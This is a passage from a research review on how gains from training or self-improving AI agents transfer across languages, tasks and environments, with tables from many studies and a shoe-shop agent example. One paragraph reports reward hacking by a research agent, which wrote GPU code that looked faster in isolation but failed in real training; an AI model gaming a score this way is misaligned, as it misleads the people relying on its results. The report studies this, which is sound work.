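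The averages hide large differences between models. Among the three Qwen3 models that had already been trained in reasoning and instruction-following, the English-to-Spanish ratio on trained puzzles was 0.62 for the smallest, 0.90 for the middle one and 0.99 for the largest. Dobler and colleagues trained each model only once in each language, so it is unclear how much of this spread would remain if the training were repeated.

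One likely reason so much carried over is that the models kept reasoning in English, so after the first step they worked on a Spanish puzzle as they would an English one. In the runs described here, a correct answer earned a bonus if the reasoning was in English. After training in one language, the models still reasoned in English on about 90 percent of problems in languages they had not trained in.

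Tool-using agents may do something similar. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that these agents used translation more than any other tool on every non-English benchmark it adapted, and that about 99 percent of the characters in their reasoning were basic Latin, even when the task was in the script used for Hindi. But the agent has to recognise when it needs a translation. *Translate-R1* (2026) reports that a baseline model was overconfident and so called its translation tool too rarely in languages it had never seen. It uses RL to teach a model when to translate, and penalises each unnecessary call.

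Having the backbone reason in English would not solve the shop's problem with the keyword rule, because the rule sorts messages before the backbone reasons about them.

### Losses outside the training tasks

Dobler and colleagues also found severe regressions, nearly all of them on tasks that the models had not practised. Nine of the new puzzle types, such as sorting a list of English words or spelling one backwards, contain English words whatever language the instructions are in. After training in Swahili, Qwen3-4B lost 19.2 points on these tasks with English instructions and 14.3 with Spanish instructions. It gained 6.6 points with Swahili instructions, so a developer who tested only in Swahili would have seen an improvement. Training in Telugu had a similar effect.

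Spanish training raised Qwen3-4B's score on the same nine tasks by about 4 points in both English and Spanish, so it did not cause this problem. This matters to the shop because its agent will often read a Spanish message alongside English order records.

The results differed on hard mathematics problems from PolyMath, a benchmark of competition-style problems in many languages. The table shows the change in score for the same three Qwen3 models.

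| Model | Training language | Change in English | Change in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −3.3 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Spanish | −8.1 | −6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | All eleven | −7.3 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | −6.7 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Spanish | −34.1 | −21.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | All eleven | −36.2 | −28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | −6.8 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Spanish | −18.6 | −7.7 |
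| Qwen3-8B | All eleven | −10.7 | −9.8 |

Training in English hurt all three models' scores on hard Spanish mathematics less than training in Spanish did. The loss would have been easy to miss, because the copy of Qwen3-4B that lost 21.3 points on hard Spanish problems had gained 11.5 points on the Spanish puzzles it practised and half a point on easy Spanish mathematics. Training on a mix of all eleven languages, in which about one problem in eleven was in English, didn't reliably help.

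The researchers do not establish why this happens. They left out a common safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the original model. They think the penalty could have reduced the losses but might also have limited the gains.

Models that had only been pretrained on text behaved differently. After training in English, Qwen3-8B-Base gained 15.6 points on hard mathematics in English and 16.7 in Spanish. Its scores started very low, so they had little room to fall. The shop's agent would almost certainly be built on a finished model, and further training could damage skills that model had already learned.

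The same contrast makes the large gains in these experiments harder to interpret. Averaged over runs in all eleven languages, training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on easy mathematics in the training language by 61 points, but the finished Qwen3-4B's by only 1 point. Their final scores were within about 4 points of each other. Much of the base model's gain may therefore have come from learning basic skills that finished models already have, such as reasoning step by step and giving the answer in the required form. These probably carry over between languages more easily than a new skill does.

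### Practice in other languages

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Beyond English-Centric Training* that gains from training in a language other than English might transfer to other languages as well as gains from training in English, or even better. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on translations of the same mathematics problems in different languages and tested it on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems. They also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

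| Training | Accuracy in English (%) | Accuracy in Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4 | 57.7 |
| Supervised, English | 64.7 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, English | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GRPO, Chinese | 86.1 | 81.1 |
| GRPO, German | 91.0 | 82.7 |

Training with GRPO in English raised scores by 22.4 points in English and 19.6 in Spanish. The transfer ratio is 0.88, the same as the average Dobler and colleagues found across nine models. But training in German led to higher scores in both English and Spanish than training in English did, which is surprising for the English score. A second model, SmolLM3-3B-Base, also scored higher in Spanish after German training than after English training (85.6 percent against 81.0), though slightly lower in English.

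The larger experiment gives little evidence that practice in German generally works better than practice in English. Averaged over its nine models, German practice raised Spanish scores on the trained puzzles by only 1.1 points more than English practice did, and raised English scores by 2.1 points less. The advantage that Huang and colleagues found may depend on their models or their problems. They tested each model six times on MGSM, which averages out random variation in the answers but not differences between training runs.

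They also conclude that RL generalises across languages better than supervised fine-tuning. The difference is large on MGSM, but it disappears for Spanish on a harder set of 500 mathematics problems. Supervised training in English raised the Spanish score from 36.6 to 57.2 percent, and GRPO, the RL method, raised it to 56.6. In Japanese, supervised training reached 18.1 percent and GRPO reached 54.2. For a shop moving from English to Spanish, the choice of method may matter less than the averages over many languages suggest.

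There is better evidence that training in two languages helps. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on English problems, its scores in ten other languages rose by 3.2 points on average. When they repeated the training with a Russian version of each problem added, the average gain in those ten languages was about 7.3 points. The English score ended 0.8 points lower than with English training alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

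Adding Russian had doubled the number of training examples, so the researchers also trained a model on twice as many English problems. It averaged 55.8 percent over all eleven languages, compared with 54.2 for the original English set and 57.9 for English and Russian together. Using the same problems in both languages helped more than using different problems in each. Seeing each problem in both languages seems to teach the model that the answer doesn't depend on the language. For the shop, this suggests translating some of its English practice cases into Spanish, even though new Spanish cases would add more variety.

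Further languages also helped, but by less. The starting model again made a large difference. Yang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B in English and averaged their accuracy over four benchmarks and eleven languages. The base version rose from 12.0 to 22.5 percent, while the version that already followed instructions rose only from 22.5 to 23.5 percent.

*IRIS* (Gupta, Vyalla and colleagues, 2026) trains models directly in the target languages, Hindi and Marathi, both alone and paired with English. The method starts with supervised training on easy problems and moves on to harder ones. It then uses GRPO on partly solved problems, removing more of the solution at each stage until the model has to solve the whole problem. The researchers report improvements of up to 15.8 percent over strong baselines on the hardest Hindi problems. This figure reflects the whole method, so it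 is unclear how much of the improvement comes from training in Hindi.

### Prompts for several languages

Prompts are easier to change than weights, and a single English prompt can serve customers in every language. In *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They tested 1,000 random combinations of instructions on three models, in English, Spanish, Chinese, French and Hindi. The questions covered academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement.

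Translating the system prompt into the language of the question improved the results only slightly, and the content of the prompt made more difference. Instructions to reason step by step were associated with higher accuracy and smaller differences between languages. Instructions to play a role or write in a certain style were associated with lower accuracy, sometimes because the model focused on the style at the expense of the question. An improvement loop at the shop might well add a style instruction, such as "answer like a cheerful sales assistant", if English-speaking customers liked the result.

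Zhang and colleagues then ran an automatic search for better prompts. Half of a prompt's score came from average accuracy over the five languages, a quarter from keeping accuracy similar between them, and the rest from consistent answers and similar answer lengths. After 25 rounds, the search had improved all four measures by 5 to 10 percent, although overfitting began to reduce accuracy and consistency in the later rounds. With the improved prompts, models also reasoned more often in the language of the question and less often in English, except in Hindi, where the share of English hardly changed. Reasoning in English may therefore be one way that gains reach other languages, but it isn't the only way to do well in them.

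This search rewarded good results in Spanish from the start. It shows that one prompt can improve several languages at once when the score includes them, but it does not test whether a prompt tuned only on English also works in Spanish.

Prompt optimisation can raise a model's accuracy nearly as much in Spanish as in English. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (2025) reports that the best optimiser raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 27B on MGSM from 57.5 to 89.2 percent in English and from 55.0 to 84.2 percent in Spanish. These scores don't establish that a prompt tuned in one language helps in the other, since tuning separately for each language could produce the same gains.

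Autogenesis comes closest to testing that, because it practised only in English. Its gains on AppWorld and SkillsBench mostly carried over to Urdu, at ratios between 0.6 and 0.8 for full translations. It also avoided the losses that the RL agents had on Gemma. But it changed prompts, tools and memory together, so its results can't show how well the prompts alone would have transferred.

### From English to Spanish

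A transfer ratio near 0.9 between English and Spanish is a reasonable starting guess when a model improves through RL on problems with checkable answers. At that ratio, if the shop's agent gained 15 points on English messages, it would gain about 13 on Spanish ones. The guess is least reliable for small models, judging by Qwen3-1.7B's ratio of 0.62, and it doesn't account for skills that the training might damage.

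Customer service also differs from these puzzles in ways that could lower the ratio. A puzzle contains everything the model needs, and its answer is the same in every language. A refund request may require several tool calls and a question to the customer, and the refund policy may differ between countries. AppWorld tasks also require tool calls, and AgentEvolver's ratio on them was only 0.6 with its original backbone. But that test was in Urdu, so the lower ratio could come from the language, the longer tasks or both. With Gemma, AgentEvolver gained slightly more in translated Urdu than in English, which makes a typical ratio for agents even harder to estimate.

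None of the experiments in this section improved an agent on English customer-service tasks and tested it in Spanish before and after the improvement. Much of the material for such an experiment exists. Ray and colleagues, for instance, have 150 customer-service tasks in matching English and Spanish versions. A researcher could let an agent practise on half of the English tasks and test it on the other half in both languages, before and after the practice. Testing it on Spanish versions of the practised tasks would partly measure whether it remembered the solutions.

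## Experiments that move agents with rewritten memory, prompts or code to new tasks

In Dobler and colleagues' experiments, gains carried over much better to a new language than to new types of puzzle, though some of the new types were also harder. Those models had learned by changing their weights, but agents that rewrite their notes, prompts or code face the same problem on new tasks. Suppose the shoe shop asks its refund agent to order stock from suppliers as well. The agent's note about counting the refund period from the delivery date is useless for ordering stock, but a habit of checking dates before acting might help.

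### Six games and five distances

Xu and colleagues built SelfImprove-Bench to measure how far such gains carry over to new tasks. It has six games, in pairs that mainly require the same ability. Farm (choosing crops to plant and sell) and Combat (a card game with a series of fights) require planning. Sweepmine (a game like Minesweeper) and Hero (inferring hidden rules from demonstrations) require reasoning. A version of Minecraft and a maze game called Astray require exploration.

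An agent practises on a series of tasks from one game and may change itself after each task. The researchers compare versions of the agent at five levels, G0 to G4, which are increasingly different from what it practised. They tried three improvement methods on each game, which gives 18 cases at most of the levels.

| Level | What the agent is tested on | Cases in which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
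| G0 | Practice tasks, replayed later in the run | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New tasks from the same game, equally hard | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder tasks from the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game that demands the same ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that demands a different ability | 5 of 8 |

The methods differ in what they can rewrite. ACE keeps a playbook of written advice, while AHE revises the prompt, the tools and the rest of the harness. In HyperAgents, an improver edits the code of the game-playing agent. The backbone model stays fixed.

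Gains are less common at G2 and G3 than at G1, but the replayed tasks don't fit this pattern. With ACE, the score on new Sweepmine boards rose from 0.134 to 0.316, while the score on replayed boards fell from 0.239 to 0.193. A replay compares the agent partway through the run with the agent that first attempted the task, whereas the other levels compare the agent at the start and end of the run. An agent that improved at some stages and got worse at others could therefore gain on one test and lose on the other. The difference could also be due to chance, since Xu and colleagues report no repeat runs or error bars.

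In Combat, large gains carried over to harder tasks. AHE's score rose from 0.674 to 1.427 at the practised difficulty and from 0.301 to 1.196 on harder tasks. (Scores can exceed 1 because the benchmark compares agents with a search program that doesn't always find the best solution.) Both AHE and HyperAgents had written programs that search for the best cards to play, and such a program works in any fight with the same rules. ACE could only add advice to its playbook, and gained 0.059 at the practised difficulty and 0.158 on harder tasks. The shop might see a similar difference between code that calculates refund deadlines and a note to count carefully.

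### The headroom index

Xu and colleagues report most results with the measure mentioned earlier, which they call the headroom-closed index:

headroom index = (after − before) / (reference − before).

An agent that reaches the reference score gets 100 percent. The results for new Farm tasks show how the index can mislead.

| Method | Score before | Score after | Change | Distance to reference | Headroom index |
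|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.997 | 1.145 | +0.148 | 0.182 | +81% |
| AHE | 1.105 | 1.080 | −0.025 | 0.074 | −34% |
| HyperAgents | 1.048 | 1.179 | +0.131 | 0.131 | +100% |

AHE lost about 2 percent of its score, but its loss on the index was 34 percent because it started so close to the reference. If it had started at 0.5, the same drop in score would have been a loss of about 4 percent on the index. ACE gained more points than HyperAgents but less on the index.

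The reference for Farm is 1.179, HyperAgents' final score. If the researchers had added a better method and raised the reference to match it, the index would have fallen for both ACE and HyperAgents without any change in how they played. The index is also undefined when an agent starts at the reference, because the formula then divides by zero. AHE therefore has no index on the harder Minecraft tasks, even though its fall from 1.000 to 0.600 is the largest drop in the results.

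### From one game to another

The next table shows changes in the raw scores when an agent practised one game and then played the other game in the pair.

| Practised game and test game | ACE | AHE | HyperAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm, then Combat | +0.063 | +0.118 | −0.001 |
| Combat, then Farm | +0.126 | −0.018 | +0.143 |
| Sweepmine, then Hero | −0.027 | −0.020 | −0.015 |
| Hero, then Sweepmine | +0.100 | +0.168 | +0.178 |
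| Minecraft, then Astray | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.200 |
| Astray, then Minecraft | +0.050 | +0.045 | −0.050 |

With all three methods, practice on Hero raised scores on Sweepmine, while practice on Sweepmine lowered scores on Hero. The evidence for the gains is stronger because they were several times larger than the losses. The agents had scored only about 0.1 on Hero before any practice, so their scores there could not fall much. The evidence from the exploration results is weaker still, because they rest on five fixed test tasks per game.

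Practice on Hero lowered HyperAgents' score on new Hero tasks from 0.100 to 0.085 but raised its Sweepmine score from 0.086 to 0.264. Practice on Sweepmine itself raised that score only to 0.205. The agent may have learned something useful that didn't show on Hero because the tasks were too hard, or one of the scores may have been high by chance.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model label the 915 pieces of advice and code that the final agents kept. It labeled 36.5 percent of those kept by HyperAgents as applying beyond the game in which the agent had learned them, compared with 14.2 percent for ACE and 7.8 percent for AHE. Yet HyperAgents gained in only two of the six rows of the table, while ACE gained in four and AHE in three, so a change that looks general may still not help elsewhere.

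At G4, the researchers tested only HyperAgents. In three of the eight directions, it scored higher than it had after practising the target game directly. But in two of those three, the target was Hero, where direct practice had made it worse.

### An agent that rewrites its own research code

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that gains can carry over. The paper's system, AIDE², improves an AI research agent. The agent receives code and a way to score it, such as the accuracy of the model the code trains, and edits the code to raise the score.

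In the inner loop, the agent tries one edit after another and sees a public score for each, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. It then submits one version, which the system scores on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score over three kinds of tasks: training models, devising algorithms for hard puzzles, and improving other agents' harnesses.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. The system grades the rewritten agent the same way and keeps it only if its grade beats the current best. The fixed budget prevents a rewrite from winning just by using more resources. The hidden data make it harder to win with edits that exploit the public score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best on the public score.

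In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The system used the hidden scores to choose among the rewrites, so the winner's grade probably includes some luck, as in Hu and Tang's experiments, and the rise is not yet evidence of transfer. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. The table gives means with one standard error.

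| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 steps | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (puzzle algorithms) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (training models) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

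The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, but the first three used new tasks of kinds the agent had already practised. The researchers classify only the weather test as out-of-distribution. It has a single task, which is to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program. Each agent attempted it three times.

The improved agents found much the same solution on every attempt, while the starting agent found a comparable one at most once. If the final and starting agents both had a 50% chance of finding it on each attempt, a result this favourable to the final agent would still occur about once in 16 comparisons. The version from step 47 also succeeded three times out of three, which makes luck less likely. But we can't tell from one forecasting program how the agent would do in other sciences. The weather task also had an important similarity to the practice tasks,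 since the agent was still editing code to raise a numerical score.

The gains may have carried over because the accepted rewrites changed how the agent manages its attempts, which doesn't depend on whether the code trains a model or forecasts the weather. The starting agent copied the code and output of every earlier attempt into its prompts, and in five FML-Bench runs they no longer fitted into the model's context window. The final agent uses a short summary instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run and left more of the budget for further attempts. It also keeps several approaches going, where the starting agent always built on its best attempt so far, and every five steps it reworks its best solution in a different style. In the shop, a better way to summarise long conversations would similarly help with both refunds and stock orders.

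The starting agent was a pared-down version of an older one, so some of the improvement may come from fixing faults that a mature agent wouldn't have. The final agent clearly beats the human-built agent on ALE-Bench. Its lead on MLE-Bench is about one standard error of the difference, and the two are practically equal on FML-Bench. All the researchers work at Weco AI, which develops both agents, so replication by an outside group would make the evidence much stronger.

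The gains also carried over to some other backbone models. The inner agents used Gemini 3 Flash during practice, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the weather test and GPT-5.4 on FML-Bench. But with Claude Fable 5, the final agent scored within one standard error of the starting agent on MLE-Bench.

Reward hacking also became less common in writing fast code for graphics processors, a kind of task the system had not practised. The researchers counted a case as reward hacking if the code was faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half its speedup inside a program that trains a model. The starting agent did this in 55 percent of 38 cases and the final agent in 32 percent. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score, which may have helped, but the researchers did not test which rewrite caused the change.

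### Carrying over the skill of improvement

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved research agent is also better at improving agents. They put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Over three runs each, the best grades averaged 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. They consider the comparison inconclusive because the runs varied so much.

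Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HYPERAGENTS*, found clearer evidence that this skill can carry over. They introduced the system that Xu and colleagues later tested on games. Each agent combines a task agent that does the job with a meta agent that rewrites both the task agent and itself. The agents practised two jobs together, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. The score on new papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, even though the agents had practised writing rewards for walking and were tested on writing rewards for raising the robot's body.

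The researchers then moved the agents to a third job, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agents scored 0.0 at first, so their gains on the earlier jobs had not carried over directly. To measure separately how well the meta agent could improve task agents, they froze it, let it produce up to 50 new task agents and measured the gain of the best one. They repeated this five times with each combination of parts.

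| What the researchers carried over | Median gain in mathematics grading | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| The task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| The meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which had learned to record each version's score and keep notes on what had gone wrong and what to try next. An earlier system used fixed self-improvement instructions written by people. It showed no such benefit, even though the researchers had adapted those instructions to the practice jobs.

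Part of the 0.63 gain could come from correcting the answer format. The initial score was 0.0 because the answers were in the wrong format, and the backbone may already have been able to grade many mathematics solutions correctly. The starting meta agent, whose entire instruction was to modify any part of the code, still failed to correct even the format in most runs.

The advantage also shrank with time. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing and ran the system for 200 rounds, agents with transferred experience reached 0.640 and those that started afresh 0.610, a difference that is not statistically significant. If the shop's agent had learned how to improve from its work on refunds, it might get good at ordering stock sooner than an agent that started afresh, but it would not necessarily end up better.

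The experiments on games hardly tested this skill, because none of the changes that HyperAgents kept there affected the improver. In a separate experiment on Combat, Xu and colleagues explicitly allowed changes to the improver while the system rewrote an existing harness. One version reached 1.326 when the improver could change and 1.207 when it could not. The result favours letting the improver change, but it is only one comparison.

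### Memory and skills from another domain

Whereas *HYPERAGENTS* transferred code, *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) transferred what an agent had written down. The system stores records of individual steps and looks for procedures that recur in at least two episodes. If a procedure seems to have helped and newer evidence still supports it, the system turns it into a skill with instructions on when to use it and how to check the result. It stores facts about the environment separately.

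The researchers tested this in five domains: searching for information, mathematics, software repair, programming problems and office work. For six pairs of domains, they compared an agent that practised only in the target domain with one that received memory and skills from the other domain before practising in the target. The transferred material raised the success rate in all six pairs, by 2.56 to 5.13 percentage points (3.93 on average). In four pairs, the agent that received it also did less work per task.

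These gains amount to only a few tasks. The smallest and largest were both on the programming problems, at one and two extra tasks out of 39. If transfer had no effect and each pair were an independent coin toss, the chance of six gains out of six would be 1 in 64. But the pairs are not all independent, because the two transfers into programming share the same comparison agent, and one unlucky result for that agent would make both transfers look like gains.

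The agents also continued to learn in the target domain, so the experiment measures the value of a head start. It doesn't show what would happen if the shop's agent had to order stock on its first day with only its notes on refunds. With further practice, this system can drop bad advice, because it lowers a skill's reliability score after failures and eventually stops offering the skill.

How an agent stores its experience seems to matter a great deal. When Tang and colleagues put all experiences into one undivided memory, the agent did worse than an agent with no lasting memory in three of the five domains. In office work, for example, it solved 37.9 percent of tasks, compared with 44.8 percent without lasting memory and 53.4 percent with the full system. The agent had practised in the same domain in which it was tested, so an undivided memory can lower performance even when the domain doesn't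 change.

### When memory is worse than no memory

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, found the same harm with five other memory methods. Their own system lets several agents share lessons from successes and failures. For each new task, it selects a few lessons, partly by how similar they are to the task and partly by how well agents did on earlier tasks with those lessons in their prompts.

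The main test used GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading documents and doing calculations. The agents built their memories on 165 GAIA practice questions, then answered 301 new ones with the memories frozen. Another test used household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

| Memory method | GAIA, GPT-5.6 Luna (%) | GAIA, Qwen3-Next-80B (%) | ALFWorld, Qwen3.8-27B (%) |
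|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.17 | 27.57 | 84.7 |
| AgentKB | 46.51 | 28.90 | 88.3 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.18 | 26.91 | 85.0 |
| ExpGraph | 47.51 | 27.24 | 88.3 |
| Mem0 | 44.85 | 25.91 | 84.7 |
| LightMem | 41.86 | 21.59 | 81.8 |
| XferAgent | 52.16 | 29.57 | 88.7 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, all five competing methods scored below the agent without memory, and with Qwen3-Next-80B four of them did. The practice and test questions came from the same benchmark, so these low scores aren't mainly due to a large shift between the two sets. On the household tasks, only LightMem scored below the agent without memory.

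XferAgent's lead seems to depend on choosing the right lessons. Its GAIA score fell to 48.17 percent, the same as without memory, when Li and colleagues removed the information about earlier outcomes, and to 46.84 percent when each agent could use only its own lessons.

Some of the differences between methods could be noise, including XferAgent's 4-point lead over no memory with GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate test of XferAgent's settings, four changes did not affect which lessons the agent received, but its accuracy on 45 questions was still 7 to 11 percentage points lower than with the default settings. Random differences shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so swings of that size correspond to roughly 3 to 4 points on 301 questions. LightMem's deficit of about 6 points is less likely to be chance, because it is larger and recurs with the second backbone.

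Li and colleagues also report that accuracy on the practice questions rose to 74.55 percent over three passes, compared with 52.12 percent without memory. The 74.55 percent figure includes every question solved on any attempt so far, so it would tend to rise with repeated attempts even if the agents learned nothing.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them can explain why some agents kept their gains on new tasks and others did not.

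| Study | Practice tasks | Test tasks | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | One game | The same game, then other games | Advice, prompts and code | 18 cases at most levels, no repeats reported |
| Srikanth and colleagues | Three kinds of research task | New tasks of similar kinds, and one weather task | Harness code | One improvement run tested outside |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two unrelated jobs together | A third job, with further attempts | Task agent and meta agent | Five runs per method |
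| Tang and colleagues | One domain | Another domain, after practice there | Memory and skills | Six pairs of domains |
| Li and colleagues | Questions from one benchmark | New questions from that benchmark | Shared and private memory | 301 test questions per backbone |

The variety of its practice tasks could plausibly explain AIDE²'s success. A change that helps with only one kind of research task raises the average grade only a little, so the outer loop favours changes that help with several kinds. Xu and colleagues tested variety on a smaller scale. HyperAgents scored 0.772 on new Combat tasks after practising repeatedly on a single task of the same difficulty, and 1.433 after practising on different tasks of that difficulty. Variety didn't help at the same difficulty in Hero, where scores were very low, and mixing easy and hard tasks lowered the Combat scores. Testing whether variety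 made AIDE²'s gains transfer would require running it on only one kind of research task and evaluating the result on the same outside benchmarks.

The similarity between practice and test tasks does not consistently predict whether gains carry over. In Xu and colleagues' games, gains were less common in a new game than on new tasks from the old one. Comparing across studies does not show the same pattern. Li and colleagues' memories often hurt performance on new GAIA questions that resembled the practice questions, while skills from one of Tang and colleagues' domains helped in a quite different one. This may be because Li and colleagues froze the memories before the test, whereas Tang and colleagues let their agents keep learning. Nobody knows whether the six gains between domains would survive without that further practice.

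The content of the changes probably matters more. AIDE² rewrote how the agent searches and how it keeps its prompts short, and the meta agents in *HYPERAGENTS* learned to keep records of their own progress, whereas most of the changes in the game experiments concerned a particular game. But this doesn't easily explain why HyperAgents, which kept the largest share of general advice in those experiments, gained least often in the other game of a pair. Comparing ACE's written advice with AHE's code doesn't settle the matter, because the two methods also differ in how they propose and accept changes.

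The two studies with the largest gains also began with agents that had obvious faults. AIDE²'s starting agent could fill its prompts until they no longer fit, and the first agents in *HYPERAGENTS* could not answer in the required format. Fixing such faults helps with nearly any task. Similarly, Dobler and colleagues found that models that had only been pretrained gained far more than finished ones. A shop that already uses a well-built agent has fewer such faults to fix, so it should expect smaller gains from the same methods, and a larger share of what its agent learns will concern refunds.

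Some of the conflict could also come from luck in which run was tested. Srikanth and colleagues used the outside benchmarks to test only the agents from the run in which AIDE² accepted seven rewrites. They completed two further improvement runs, in which it accepted only two and four. Testing the agents from those two runs would cost much less than new improvement runs and would show how far the result depends on one good run.

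## Experiments that train an agent's weights in one environment and test it in another

Most of the agents that learned one task and moved to another kept their backbone model fixed and rewrote the text or code around it. Training the weights changes the backbone model, so the agent takes whatever it has learned, good or bad, into every later task.

### Reward from a single environment

In these experiments, an environment is a program that describes a situation to an agent, carries out the agent's action and reports the result. WebShop, for example, simulates an online shop. The agent gets a request for a product, such as a slim-fit shirt for less than 30 dollars. It types a search or clicks a button, reads the page that comes back, and continues until it buys something or runs out of turns. The program rewards the agent according to how well the purchase fits the request. In ALFWorld, the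 text-based household simulation, a typical task is to find two knives and put them in a drawer.

Most of these studies use GRPO, the form of RL that Dobler and colleagues also used. The aim is to find the weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = the expected reward over tasks from the training environment.

The training objective J includes only the reward from WebShop, so two sets of weights that earn the same reward there score equally, even if only one of them also works well in ALFWorld. Because the agent uses the same weights in every environment, an update that helps it buy shirts in WebShop may also change how it looks for knives in ALFWorld.

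Training often includes a safeguard that Dobler and colleagues left out, a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers. But the penalty is calculated on text the model writes in the training environment, so it limits changes in the model's behavior elsewhere only indirectly.

### Five environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, in WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA, TextCraft and BabyAI. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts Minecraft items with text commands, and in BabyAI, it moves through a grid of rooms.

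Within one environment, the gains carried over well to tasks of a different difficulty. The researchers classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the untrained 7B model solved them. Training on easy WebShop tasks alone raised the model's score from 44.1 to 88.1 on easy tasks and from 17.4 to 77.5 on hard ones. *Pushing the Error Frontier* (2026) reports a similar result with another training method. Its 4B agent completed 91.8 percent of ALFWorld's unseen tasks, close to its score on the seen ones.

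The gains carried over far less to other environments. The table shows how many points the 7B model gained or lost in each environment after training in one of them.

| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
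| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of 0.08. The 3B model gained an average of 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. In Dobler and colleagues' experiment, the transfer ratio from English to Spanish puzzles was 0.88.

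The average is small, but some individual effects are large. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, more than it raised the SearchQA score. Before training, the model often pasted the whole request into the shop's search box, but afterward it searched for the key details.

Training in BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's dependence on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That explanation doesn't account for the 3B model, whose WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. In ALFWorld, BabyAI training harmed the 3B model but not the larger one. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so these differences could come from model size or from chance. Developers who test their training on a small model to save money could be misled about its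 effect on a larger one.

Transfer can also depend on its direction. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a study of six social environments, found that training a 4B model to schedule meetings made it worse at haggling and job interviews. Even changes within one environment can lower performance. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* describes 7B agents that scored almost perfectly with a fixed set of tools but did worse after changes such as new tool names or a different format for the tools' replies.

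### One environment after another

The shop could avoid relying on transfer by also training its refund agent to order stock, but the second round of training might damage what the agent learned in the first. Xi and colleagues tested for this damage in all 20 ordered pairs of their environments.

After further training in another environment, the agents' scores in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average. The largest fall was about 9 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA. BabyAI training had greatly lowered the untrained model's WebShop score, but it had almost no effect on an agent that had already trained in WebShop, which scored 86.5 there before the BabyAI training and 86.4 after it.

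In 15 of the 20 pairs Xi and colleagues tested, the agent's final score in the second environment was lower than that of an agent trained only there. The average difference over all pairs was 2.3 points. For instance, an agent trained in ALFWorld and then in BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for one trained only in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents generally did at least as well in the second environment as agents trained only there.

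The worst losses could occur in a third environment, where the agent had not trained. The BabyAI score rose from 67.0 before any training to 72.9 after training in ALFWorld, then fell to 49.7 after further training in WebShop. Testing the agent only in the two environments where it trained would miss this loss.

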